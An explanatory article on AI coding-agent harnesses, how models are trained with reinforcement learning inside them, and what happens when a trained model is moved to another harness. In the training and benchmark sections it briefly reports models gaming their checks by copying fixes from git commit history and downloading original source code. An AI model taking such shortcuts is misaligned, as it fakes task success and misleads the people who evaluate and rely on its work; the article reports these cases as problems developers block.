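# Training AI models inside their agent harnesses, and when the model can still be swapped

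## Models, harnesses and the idea of a replaceable model

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model is a trained function that takes in text, and sometimes images, and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a command. Other software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model writes down, and feeds the results back. The usual shorthand, repeated in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), is "Agent = Model + Harness". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes what the harness controls, including what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its state, how it recovers from failures and when it must stop.

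Many agents are designed on the assumption that the model is replaceable. When a better model comes out, you change a line of configuration and keep everything else. This assumption was reasonable in 2023, but it needs to be re-examined now that developers train models inside their own harnesses.

The vocabulary is still unsettled, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. Many people write "scaffold" for harness, and Anthropic treats the two as synonyms. Unlike an agent harness, an "evaluation harness" is the infrastructure that runs a benchmark and grades the results.

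### One bug fix, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early coding agent in enough detail for a reader to follow it through a repair. One example involves a 3,093-line Python file that solves Diophantine equations (equations whose solutions must be whole numbers).

The harness first builds the context, which is all the text given to the model: instructions, documentation for the available commands, a worked demonstration and the bug report. The model outputs some short reasoning and one command. Early in a run, the command usually runs a search or creates a small script to reproduce the bug. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and calls the model again.

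Once the model has found the right code, the harness displays it with line numbers (lines 401 to 409 in the example) and notes how many lines lie above and below. The model writes that the code needs a check that all the powers are the same, then emits `edit 404:407` followed by the replacement lines. This is a tool call, which is text in a format that the harness can parse and execute. The harness makes the change, runs a linter (a program that spots syntax errors) and sends back the updated view of the file. If an edit breaks the syntax, the harness discards it and returns an error message with an instruction to try again. From about the fifth turn onward, most runs consist of editing and re-running code until the model issues a command to submit. Successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, took a median of 12 steps.

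The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the history again each time, and the prompt grows with every tool call. OpenAI, describing the loop in its coding agent Codex, points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. Harnesses therefore cut down the history. The control loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ends by checking whether the accumulated context has passed a threshold for compaction, which usually means replacing older history with a summary. The complete record of a run, including all the model's inputs, its actions and their results, is called its trajectory.

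### Five parts of a harness

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the harness into five parts: system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow. They built three versions of each part for the same task and environment, which gives 3⁵ = 243 complete harnesses. The table compares some of these versions with the corresponding parts of SWE-agent.

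| Part | What it covers | In SWE-agent | A variant from Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions about role and rules | Instructions, command documentation and a demonstration | The same rules retold inside a story, with a role to play |
| Tool interface | Names, arguments and format of valid tool calls (the tool schema) | `open`, `search_dir`, `edit` and others, on top of the Linux shell | The same tools under opaque names, mixed with decoys that do nothing |
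| Observations | The form in which results come back | At most 100 lines of a file or 50 search results at once | Raw output wrapped in tags for exit code, duration and so on |
| Context management | How much history stays in view | Only the last five observations stay in full; older ones shrink to a line each | A summary replaces all but the last three turns and goes into a separate file |
| Workflow | The procedure the harness imposes | One thought and one command per step | A plan before any action, then a progress check every three steps |

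The division into five parts is for convenience, and other authors count differently. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* lists eleven aspects, including safety permissions, sandboxing (confining the agent to an isolated environment) and budget control, none of which has its own row above. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* separates the harness that ships with a coding agent from an outer harness that users add for their own project, such as files of coding conventions or tests that run before each commit. Both layers stay in place when someone replaces the model.

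### How models learn, in brief

Developers first pre-train a model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Everything after that is post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to make it more likely to reproduce examples of good output. For an agent, the examples are recorded runs, called trajectories, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them (for a bug fix, by whether the tests pass), and each update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Bai and colleagues ran both kinds of training through one harness as baselines. Fine-tuning made three passes over 12,800 recorded runs, and reinforcement learning used 128 fresh runs for each of 300 updates, so both used 38,400 runs in total, counting repeats. Reinforcement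 learning needs the harness running throughout, because every attempt passes through it, while fine-tuning needs it only to record the examples.

A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent one.

Agent developers use "co-training" to mean post-training a model on runs made through a particular harness, or adapting the model and harness together. The term is also the name of an unrelated machine-learning method in which two classifiers label data for each other.

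### What the benchmarks test

Most of the evidence on models and harnesses comes from a few benchmarks. These measure an agent's pass rate, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 resolved issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A change counts only if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests for everything else still pass. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented another subset, the 500 problems left after professional developers screened out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

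The screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model in OpenAI's contamination test could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

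*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) requires larger changes, with reference solutions averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, some of which were bought from startups so that the code would not be in anyone's training data. All models ran in a single harness, SWE-agent, and the best solved 43.6% of the 731 public problems. According to OpenAI, pass rates on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026 after an audit, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had also copied the answer from a project's commit history.

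Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-made tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated container, a set of tests and a known solution. The benchmark also includes Terminus 2, a reference harness for any model, which sends keystrokes to a terminal and reads back the screen.

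Broken tests distort comparisons between harnesses less than they distort claims about absolute ability, since a bad test rejects a correct fix whichever harness produced it. Memorized solutions are a bigger problem for these comparisons. A model that has memorized the fix hardly needs to search the code, so a poor search tool may not lower its score.

### Why the model looked replaceable

In 2023 the agent loop was set out in the prompt. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) traces it to ReAct, a prompting technique from October 2022 in which the model reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two agent programs from the spring of 2023, put such loops around general-purpose models. Those models had not been specially trained for the harness. The prompt described the harness's commands at the start of each run, and any other model that followed instructions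 well could use the same description.

The architecture of agents also suggested that the model was replaceable. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an influential framework for describing such systems, puts the language model at the core of a larger design with memory modules, a set of possible actions and a repeating decision cycle. Because the parts communicate in text, one language model can be exchanged for another without changing the connections between them.

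Treating the model as replaceable was also practical. Most people building agents used the strongest models through a paid interface and could not change the weights, so the harness was the part they could work on. The models were also the weak point. McAteer calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so it was sensible to wait for a better model and put it into the same loop.

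*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still prescribes a clean separation in which the model does all the reasoning and the harness handles execution, memory and communication. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls the Codex harness "LLM agnostic" because it communicates with models through an open interface that other models can also support. This is accurate, but a shared interface only guarantees that the harness and the model can parse each other's messages, not that a new model will work well with the tools.

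### The 2024 interface experiment

Yang and colleagues tested how much a harness could improve performance when the model stayed the same. They compared SWE-agent, which had search, viewing and editing commands they designed for language models, with an agent that had only the ordinary Linux shell. Both agents used GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

SWE-agent solved 54 of the 300 tasks (18.0%) and the shell agent solved 33 (11.0%). The paper's introduction gives a larger gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent, which had a worked demonstration in its prompt, with a shell agent that had none and solved 7.33%. Without a demonstration, SWE-agent solved 16.3%, so the gap is 7 points when both agents have demonstrations and 9 when neither does. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 7-point gap is a bit over twice its standard error, so it is probably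 real, though its size is uncertain.

They also changed one feature at a time. Taking away the `edit` command cost 7.7 points, and taking away the linter check cost 3.0. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines cost 5.3, apparently because the extra text got in the way. The oddest result concerned search. A tool that stepped through matches one by one, as human programmers' editors do, brought the score down to 12.0%, while removing the special search commands altogether left it at 15.7%. The model had a habit of paging through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. (The smallest of these differences amount to only a handful of tasks, and one shouldn't lean on them.)

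The harness mattered a great deal, but the model still seemed replaceable. Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo, with which it solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. When they switched to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it solved 10.5%, still well above the previous best system's 3.8%. They reasonably described the interface as portable.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about replaceable models tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

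One question is whether a swapped pair still works. "Works" can mean that the new model's tool calls parse, that the agent finishes tasks, or that it does as well as the new model could in some other harness. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent clearly met the first two standards, but checking the third would require trying other harnesses. Failures are ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues also found Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder to be poor agents, but Llama 3's context window held only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), too few for a long run in any harness that keeps much history.

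Another is how much of the result is due to the harness. For GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite the answer in 2024 was "most of it": OpenAI noted scores from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based setup to 28.3% with CodeR, a more elaborate harness. But the contribution of a harness need not be the same for every model. One can write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

score(*m*, *h*) = average + model effect(*m*) + harness effect(*h*) + interaction(*m*, *h*)

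where the last term is whatever belongs to the particular pairing. If the interaction is close to zero everywhere, a builder can pick the best model and the best harness separately and combine them. If it is large, the builder has to test pairs.

Yang and colleagues' results hint at an interaction between model and harness. In the older retrieval setup, where the model got some relevant files and wrote a fix in one go, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark by 3.8% to 1.3%. Inside SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo won by 12.5% to 10.5%. Because the order reverses, the effects of model and harness on these scores can't be purely additive. SWE-agent's designers had tuned it on GPT-4 Turbo, but these results don't establish that the tuning caused the reversal. GPT-4 Turbo may have been better at working over many turns. Cost may also have played a part, since each run had a $4 limit and Opus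 was more expensive to run.

How well a harness works also depends on the tasks. In 2024, Agentless was the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. A year later, Deng and colleagues decided against using it for SWE-Bench Pro because it had trouble editing several files at once.

The remaining question is which functions have moved into the model. McAteer argues that models keep absorbing the harness into their weights, after which engineers delete the redundant parts. The SWE-bench team now runs a leaderboard on which every model gets only a plain shell and a simple loop, a setup close to the one that lost the 2024 comparison. The team chose it to compare models fairly, so its use doesn't prove that purpose-built interfaces have stopped helping. A proper test would remove one function at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, and repeat this with older and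 newer models. Removing the linter check lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 3 points. If removing it doesn't lower a newer model's score on equally hard tasks, and that model's trajectories show it catching its own syntax errors, the function has probably moved into the model.

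## How a model is trained inside a harness

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside a harness in enough detail to follow step by step. Poolside, which builds coding models, ran the last stage of training for both Laguna models through the harness it ships to customers.

### One training step

A training step needs a task that a program can grade. Poolside makes many of its tasks from public git commits. The model gets the repository as it stood before the commit and a description of the problem, but not the commit's tests. Poolside keeps a task only if the original fix passes those tests and an empty fix fails them. Further filtering for quality leaves about 30,000 to 60,000 tasks from 236,000 commits.

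For each attempt, the training system starts a container with the repository inside. The model uses the harness as it would for a customer, with the same tools and message format, until it submits an answer or reaches the time or step limit. A verifier then runs the repository's tests on the result, and the system deletes the container. Several thousand containers run at once.

Developers have to block shortcuts in these containers, because the model is rewarded however it gets the tests to pass. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that a model they were training looked up fixes in the git history and downloaded the original source code from GitHub, so they hid the history and blocked most network access.

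Poolside computes the reward from a list of checks, and the first check to fail decides the score.

| How the attempt ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| Malformed tool call or message | −0.1 |
| Model quit after too few tool calls | −0.1 |
| Time or steps ran out | 0 |
| Model finished, tests failed | 0 |
| Model finished, tests passed | 1 |

Each tool call that leads to an error adds a further penalty of 0.05, applied only to that step's tokens. Passing the tests is the only way to earn a positive reward. The penalties also depend on the harness, since it defines what counts as a malformed call.

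The last step is to update the model's weights. A trajectory mixes text that the model wrote with text that the harness inserted, such as instructions, file contents and test output. The trainer marks every token the model wrote with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and the update makes only the tokens marked 1 more or less likely. Without this mask, the model would also learn to produce file listings and error messages, which the harness supplies. The trainer then sends the new weights to the machines that run the model. Poolside does this after every second update, so new attempts come from a nearly current model.

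### What the training maximizes

Call the system prompt *x*, the task *q* and the history of the run so far *H*ₜ. At step *t* the harness *h* builds the model's input, and the model π with weights θ samples an action:

sₜ = h(x, q, Hₜ)

aₜ ~ π_θ(· | sₜ)

At the end of the run, the whole trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) receives a reward R(τ). Training looks for the weights that make the average reward as high as possible:

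J_h(θ) = E[R(τ)], where π_θ produces τ through h

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factors. Some are the model's probabilities π_θ(aₜ | sₜ), and the others are the probabilities that the harness and the environment respond in a particular way. Only the model's probabilities contain θ, so the others drop out of the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights:

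∇J_h(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward of the run it belonged to. This doesn't require differentiating through the harness or seeing its source code.

The learned policy still depends on *h*. The harness determines which inputs occur, what each action does and, through the penalties, part of the reward. If you change the harness, the same weights produce different trajectories and a different gradient. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states that model and harness jointly determine the trajectory. The objective has no term for inputs that *h* never builds, so the model's behavior on them depends on how well it generalizes from the inputs it did see.

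Many of them probably do carry over. Reproducing a bug before trying to fix it is a good idea in any harness. (The formula also assumes a single fixed harness, whereas developers can train across several or, as in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), adapt the harness while the model learns.)

### The same edit in two formats

File editing is a habit that carries over less easily. Suppose that `stats.py` contains a function that crashes when the list is empty:

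```
def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

OpenAI's Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. The model writes a patch, in which a minus sign removes a line, a plus sign adds one, and unmarked lines show where the change belongs:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: stats.py
@@ def mean(values):
     total = sum(values)
-    return total / len(values)
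+    return total / len(values) if values else 0.0
*** End Patch
```

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses string replacement. The model supplies the old text and the new text:

```
{
  "file_path": "/repo/stats.py",
  "old_string": "return total / len(values)",
  "new_string": "return total / len(values) if values else 0.0"
}
```

Both calls produce the same file, but the model must get different details right. For string replacement, it must copy the old text exactly, including the spaces. If another function contains the same `return` line, the model must copy more of the surrounding code to identify the right one. *Chapter 6* of an online guide to coding agents explains that a patch needs correct markers and context lines, and that one call can change several files at once.

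Suppose a model writes patches with probability *p* and string replacements otherwise, and finds the right fix 40% of the time in either format. In a harness that accepts only patches and uses Poolside's penalty for malformed calls, the expected reward is 0.4p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.1, so training pushes *p* toward 1. In a harness that accepts only string replacements, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.5p, so training pushes *p* toward 0.

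The model could instead learn to use whichever format the prompt describes, a habit that would carry over to other harnesses. But if every training prompt describes patches, a model that always writes patches gets the same reward as one that follows the prompt, so the objective doesn't favor the habit that carries over.

Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. Heule and Katz work at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor that runs models from many companies. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, they write that OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches and Anthropic trains its models on string replacement. They say either kind of model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and causes more mistakes (they give no figures). Cursor therefore offers each model the format it was trained on. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, added a patch tool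 just for OpenAI's models after they did noticeably worse with string replacement, according to *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026).

### Scoring attempts against each other

A raw reward is a noisy guide, because a pass on an easy task says little about whether the model's choices were good. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts. Each attempt gets an advantage:

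Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage replaces R(τ) in the gradient, so every token the model wrote in an attempt becomes more likely if the attempt's reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

Here is a group of four attempts at one bug, scored with Poolside's rewards. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation about 0.449.

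| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 1 | 0.775 | 1.72 |
| Tests fail | 0 | −0.225 | −0.50 |
| Tests fail | 0 | −0.225 | −0.50 |
| Malformed tool call | −0.1 | −0.325 | −0.72 |

Suppose the first attempt had also failed, so that the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1. The standard deviation falls to 0.043, and the advantages become 0.58 for each of the three ordinary failures and −1.73 for the malformed call. The malformed call now gets as strong a push as the successful fix did before, and because no attempt fixed the bug, the update trains the model only on formatting.

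Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this kind of case as the reason for not dividing by the standard deviation. When all attempts in a group are equally correct, dividing greatly magnifies small differences in behavior. Without the division, the advantages in the second group would be only 0.025 and −0.075. Whether to divide therefore affects how much of the training teaches the harness's conventions and how much teaches the task. Poolside doesn't divide either. It compares each attempt with a length-weighted average of the others, and chose its algorithm after testing it against GRPO.

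If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. Poolside drops tasks that its starting model always or never solved. He et al. ran their model four times on each candidate task and kept about 5,000 tasks with mixed results. To keep the set from being too easy, they added 1,000 that the model failed every time.

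The harness also complicates the averaging. When it summarizes the history or hands a subtask to a subagent (a separate run with its own context), the attempt is no longer one continuous text, and the trainer has to cut it into several samples. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample. Suppose a successful attempt (reward 1) yields three samples and a failed one (reward 0) yields one. The mean reward is 1/2 over attempts but 3/4 over samples, so averaging over samples gives each successful sample a smaller advantage just because the harness split the run.

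He and colleagues argue for averaging over attempts, but their experiment only partly supports this. Averaging over samples gave a best validation reward of 35.0%. Switching only the advantage calculation to attempts lowered the reward to 33.1%, while also giving each attempt equal weight in the update raised it to 38.2%. These gaps are small enough that repeated runs might change the order. The gain from training as a whole is much clearer. With about 6,000 tasks, the final recipe raised the SWE-bench Verified score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, from 41.8% to 56.4%. The harness was mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent.

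### Imitation and practice

The recorded runs for supervised fine-tuning can come from a stronger "teacher" model working in the harness that the student model will use. *ClawGym* (2026) ran two teachers inside OpenClaw, a harness for personal-assistant tasks, so that the recordings would preserve its real tools and control flow.

Developers usually filter the recordings. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen model attempt 1,638 coding tasks and kept the 504 runs whose patches passed all the tests. The share they kept ranged from 54% for one repository to 18% for another, so this kind of filter tilts the training data toward easier tasks.

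Imitation is cheaper and more stable than reinforcement learning, but the student trains only on situations the teacher encountered. A weaker model will eventually make a mistake the teacher never made, and the recordings contain no example of what to do next. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. But it must sometimes succeed in order to learn from success, so many developers start with imitation.

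*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each stage of training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in this order. The team trained the model first on 892 successful teacher runs, then with GRPO on 343 tasks, spread over four harnesses. On ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday tool use, they measured how many tasks the model solved in all three attempts and how many it solved in at least one.

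| Stage | Solved three times out of three | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 39.8% |
| After imitation | 21.7% | 52.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 55.9% |

Imitation did more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of tasks the model could solve at all, while reinforcement learning mostly made it reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. Cursor saw a different pattern with Composer 2, whose average and best-of-several scores both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also add little. When Yu and colleagues ran QwenClawBench in OpenClaw, imitation added 10.3 points and reinforcement learning only 1.6.

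Song and colleagues got a larger gain from reinforcement learning in OpenClaw. Their model scored 52.6% on ClawGym-Bench after light imitation training and 62.6% after reinforcement learning. A model of the same size trained only by imitation scored 56.8%.

Poolside exposes its models to harnesses other than its own during the imitation stage. It added 1.3 billion tokens of runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and left their subagents, history summaries and automatic reminders in place. That is about 3% of the roughly 40 billion tokens in each pass over the fine-tuning data. Poolside says the variety improved generalization in its internal tests but gives no numbers. It then ran reinforcement learning through its own harness.

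### Training through a closed harness

Researchers can't easily rebuild a large commercial harness inside their training software, and some harnesses come only as compiled programs. Open projects have often trained in a simplified copy instead, which leaves a mismatch between training and use, as Yu and colleagues point out. But every harness has to call a model, and training software can observe those calls. *Agent Lightning* (2025) presented an early version of this approach, in which existing agents call a training server as they would any other model provider. Xu and colleagues apply the approach to unmodified coding harnesses, including closed ones.

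The researcher first changes the setting for the model's address so that the harness sends its calls to a proxy. The proxy identifies which company's message format the harness uses and translates the request for the model in training. It records the exact input and output tokens, along with the probability of each token the model chose, and then translates the reply back into the harness's format. The recorded calls contain all the pairs (sₜ, aₜ) needed to compute the gradient once the tests have produced a reward.

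The training record should include tokens as well as text, because the trainer needs the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". The harness returns the word as text, which is then split into "hav" and "ing" in the next prompt. Song and colleagues put the original tokens back into the record. He and colleagues object that this scores the next action under a prompt the model never received, so they start a new sample wherever the tokens diverge. Poolside, which owns both the harness and the trainer, checks after every model turn that its production software would render the conversation identically. It warns that even a missing line break can noticeably hurt the deployed model.

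Xu and colleagues trained four copies of the small Qwen3.5-4B model, each in a different coding harness, with one pass of GRPO over 293 tasks. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

| Harness | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

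The untrained model solved 3.8% of the problems in Codex but around a third of them in the other harnesses, so an inability to fix bugs can't explain the low score. Xu and colleagues attribute it to Codex's unfamiliar tools and ways of handling context and patches, and much of the gain from training must come from learning these. Even so, the trained model did worse in Codex than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses. In Qwen Code, the harness made for Qwen models, the trained model solved three more of the 500 problems than the untrained model, which could easily be chance.

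Interception also captures calls that aren't part of the main run, and trainers disagree about what to do with them. Song and colleagues discard subagent runs and the calls that summarize the history, because the final reward is weak evidence of whether a particular summary was good. Their model therefore only learns to work with whatever summaries it receives. Cursor instead trains Composer 2 to manage its own context. The model writes a summary when its context fills up, and that summary gets the same final reward as everything else in the run, so summaries that lose vital information become less likely over time. Cursor reports consistently fewer errors with this method than with a separate summarizing prompt.

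Interception makes it possible to train a model inside a closed harness, but only with access to the model's weights, because training updates them. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore train Qwen inside Claude Code, but outsiders can't do the same with Claude.

### What developers say about their own models

Poolside and Cursor have both documented training in the harness that they ship. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first pre-trained the model further on code, then ran reinforcement learning in the harness that the deployed model uses. The rewards cover more than working code. For example, Cursor penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also adds new rewards when the model develops unwanted habits, as it once did when it began to ignore its other tools and use only the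 terminal.

Cursor had taken this approach from the start. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company wrote that the first Composer should be able to call any tool in the Cursor harness during reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 followed the Composer 2 recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source side of OpenAI's Codex, described engineers and researchers developing the agent together and "making sure that tooling gets used in training". The aim is for the shipped product to resemble what the model saw in training. This is first-hand evidence of co-training, but Bolin doesn't say which models are trained this way, or whether they train in the complete harness or only with its tools.

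Cursor (2025), which worked with OpenAI to adapt its editor to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, says that Codex models get only a few tools in training and learn to search, read and edit files through the shell. This fits Bolin's remark that Codex has no dedicated tool for reading files. OpenAI thus deliberately trains its coding models to do most things in the terminal, while Cursor deliberately trains Composer not to rely on it alone. In 2026 OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor's managed selection, a move that the market research firm IDC (2026) expects to push the industry toward tighter integration of models and harnesses.

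The evidence about Anthropic is an outside account. Heule and Katz state as fact that Anthropic trains its models on string replacement, and they are well placed to notice, since Cursor gets early access to new models and spends weeks adjusting its harness to each. Claude Code's own editing tool also works by string replacement. But Anthropic could have chosen that tool because Claude already handled it well, so the match doesn't establish that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code.

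## What training ties to the harness, and how a swap fails

A model trained in one harness learns that harness's conventions as well as how to do the task. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team, which builds coding models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, treats dependence on those conventions as overfitting and divides it into three forms.

Format overfitting concerns how the model writes its actions. Suppose every tool call in training was a JSON object, but the new harness accepts only shell commands in a code block. The model may choose the right command but still write it as JSON, which the new harness can't parse.

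In context-structure overfitting, the model comes to rely on where information appears in its input. If the latest test output always came last during training, the model may overlook it in a harness that puts a summary or reminder after it.

In control-flow overfitting, a model comes to depend on the procedure its harness runs. For example, a model trained only with Bai and colleagues' plan-and-check workflow may never learn to check its progress unprompted, so in a harness with a plain loop it could follow a bad plan to the end.

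The KwaiKAT team writes that parsing failures rise significantly when the tool-call protocol changes, but gives no figures for this or for the other two forms. Its benchmark results come mainly from Claude Code, one of its training harnesses, so they don't measure how large the problem is. The classification is still useful because the three forms need different repairs. A small program can translate tool calls between formats, but it can't give a model the habit of checking its work.

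Other researchers have measured what happens after a swap, but they trained only small, open models with at most about 32 billion parameters. Larger models may well adapt better.

### Four trained models in four harnesses

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compared four trained coding models with the untrained models they came from. DCAS is a translating proxy, similar to the one Xu and colleagues used for training. Each model ran once on SWE-bench Verified, with at most 100 turns per problem.

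The four harnesses are quite different. OpenHands is a large open-source harness, and most public collections of training runs come from it. Claude Code and OpenCode both have a separate planning phase. The mini-swe-agent harness has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a shell. The table gives pass rates in percent, with each trained model's gain over its untrained base in parentheses.

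| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
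| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and the Nebius model were trained on OpenHands runs. SERA and Nex-N1 came from other training pipelines, and Nex-N1's data mixed several formats. Thangarajah and colleagues used previously published OpenHands scores for the trained models instead of rerunning the tests, so the OpenHands column is less comparable than the others.

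Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between harnesses. The evidence is consistent with this when the gap between a model's best and worst harness is measured in points. That gap is 21.0 and 13.6 points for the two untrained models, and between 27.8 and 44.2 points for the trained ones.

But the trained models also solve far more problems, which widens the gaps between harnesses. If training doubled a model's scores in two harnesses, from 10% and 20% to 20% and 40%, the gap would double too, even though both scores had risen by the same proportion. The untrained Qwen3-32B solved 3.6 times as many problems in its best harness as in its worst. That ratio is lower for Nex-N1 (3.3), the Nebius model (2.4) and SERA (2.1), and higher only for SWE-Lego (6.3).

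Training nearly always still helped in a new harness, which matters more to someone about to swap a model. Of the twelve results outside OpenHands, only SWE-Lego's 8.4% in OpenCode was below the untrained base model's score. The two models trained in OpenHands gained an average of 24.1 points there and 12.4 points in the other three harnesses, so about half of the improvement carried over, even counting SWE-Lego's result in OpenCode.

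The gains are uneven, though, so how much a model gains depends partly on the harness. The Nebius model gained 19.2 points in Claude Code but only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the difference between those gains is more than three times its standard error. The best model also changes with the harness. It is SERA in OpenHands, Nex-N1 in Claude Code, SWE-Lego in mini-swe-agent, and a tie between SERA and the Nebius model in OpenCode. SERA, the best of the four in OpenHands, is the worst in Claude Code.

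A model can gain more in another harness than in the one it was trained in. SWE-Lego, trained in OpenHands, improved by 23.6 points there and by 29.6 in mini-swe-agent, where its base model had been very weak.

Thangarajah and colleagues also trained a model of their own on 576 successful runs, all recorded in Claude Code. The model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The OpenCode gain is eight problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. Training in one harness did this model no visible harm in the others, but most of the benefit did not carry over. The researchers attribute the difference largely to planning habits. They add that the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba, tested it in several harnesses and found similarly limited transfer.

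### Unreadable calls and missing skill

SWE-Lego solved only 8.4% of the problems in OpenCode because it writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser doesn't accept. Most of its runs contained no action that the harness could carry out. The same weights solved 44.2% of the problems in Claude Code and 37.6% in mini-swe-agent, so the OpenCode score is a poor measure of the model's ability to fix bugs.

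A translator between the model and the harness could probably repair much of this. It would rewrite calls from the format the model learned into the one OpenCode accepts. This works as long as each call has a counterpart in the new harness. For example, a program can turn a string replacement into a patch. It generally can't translate a call to a search tool that the new harness lacks, unless someone builds that tool too.

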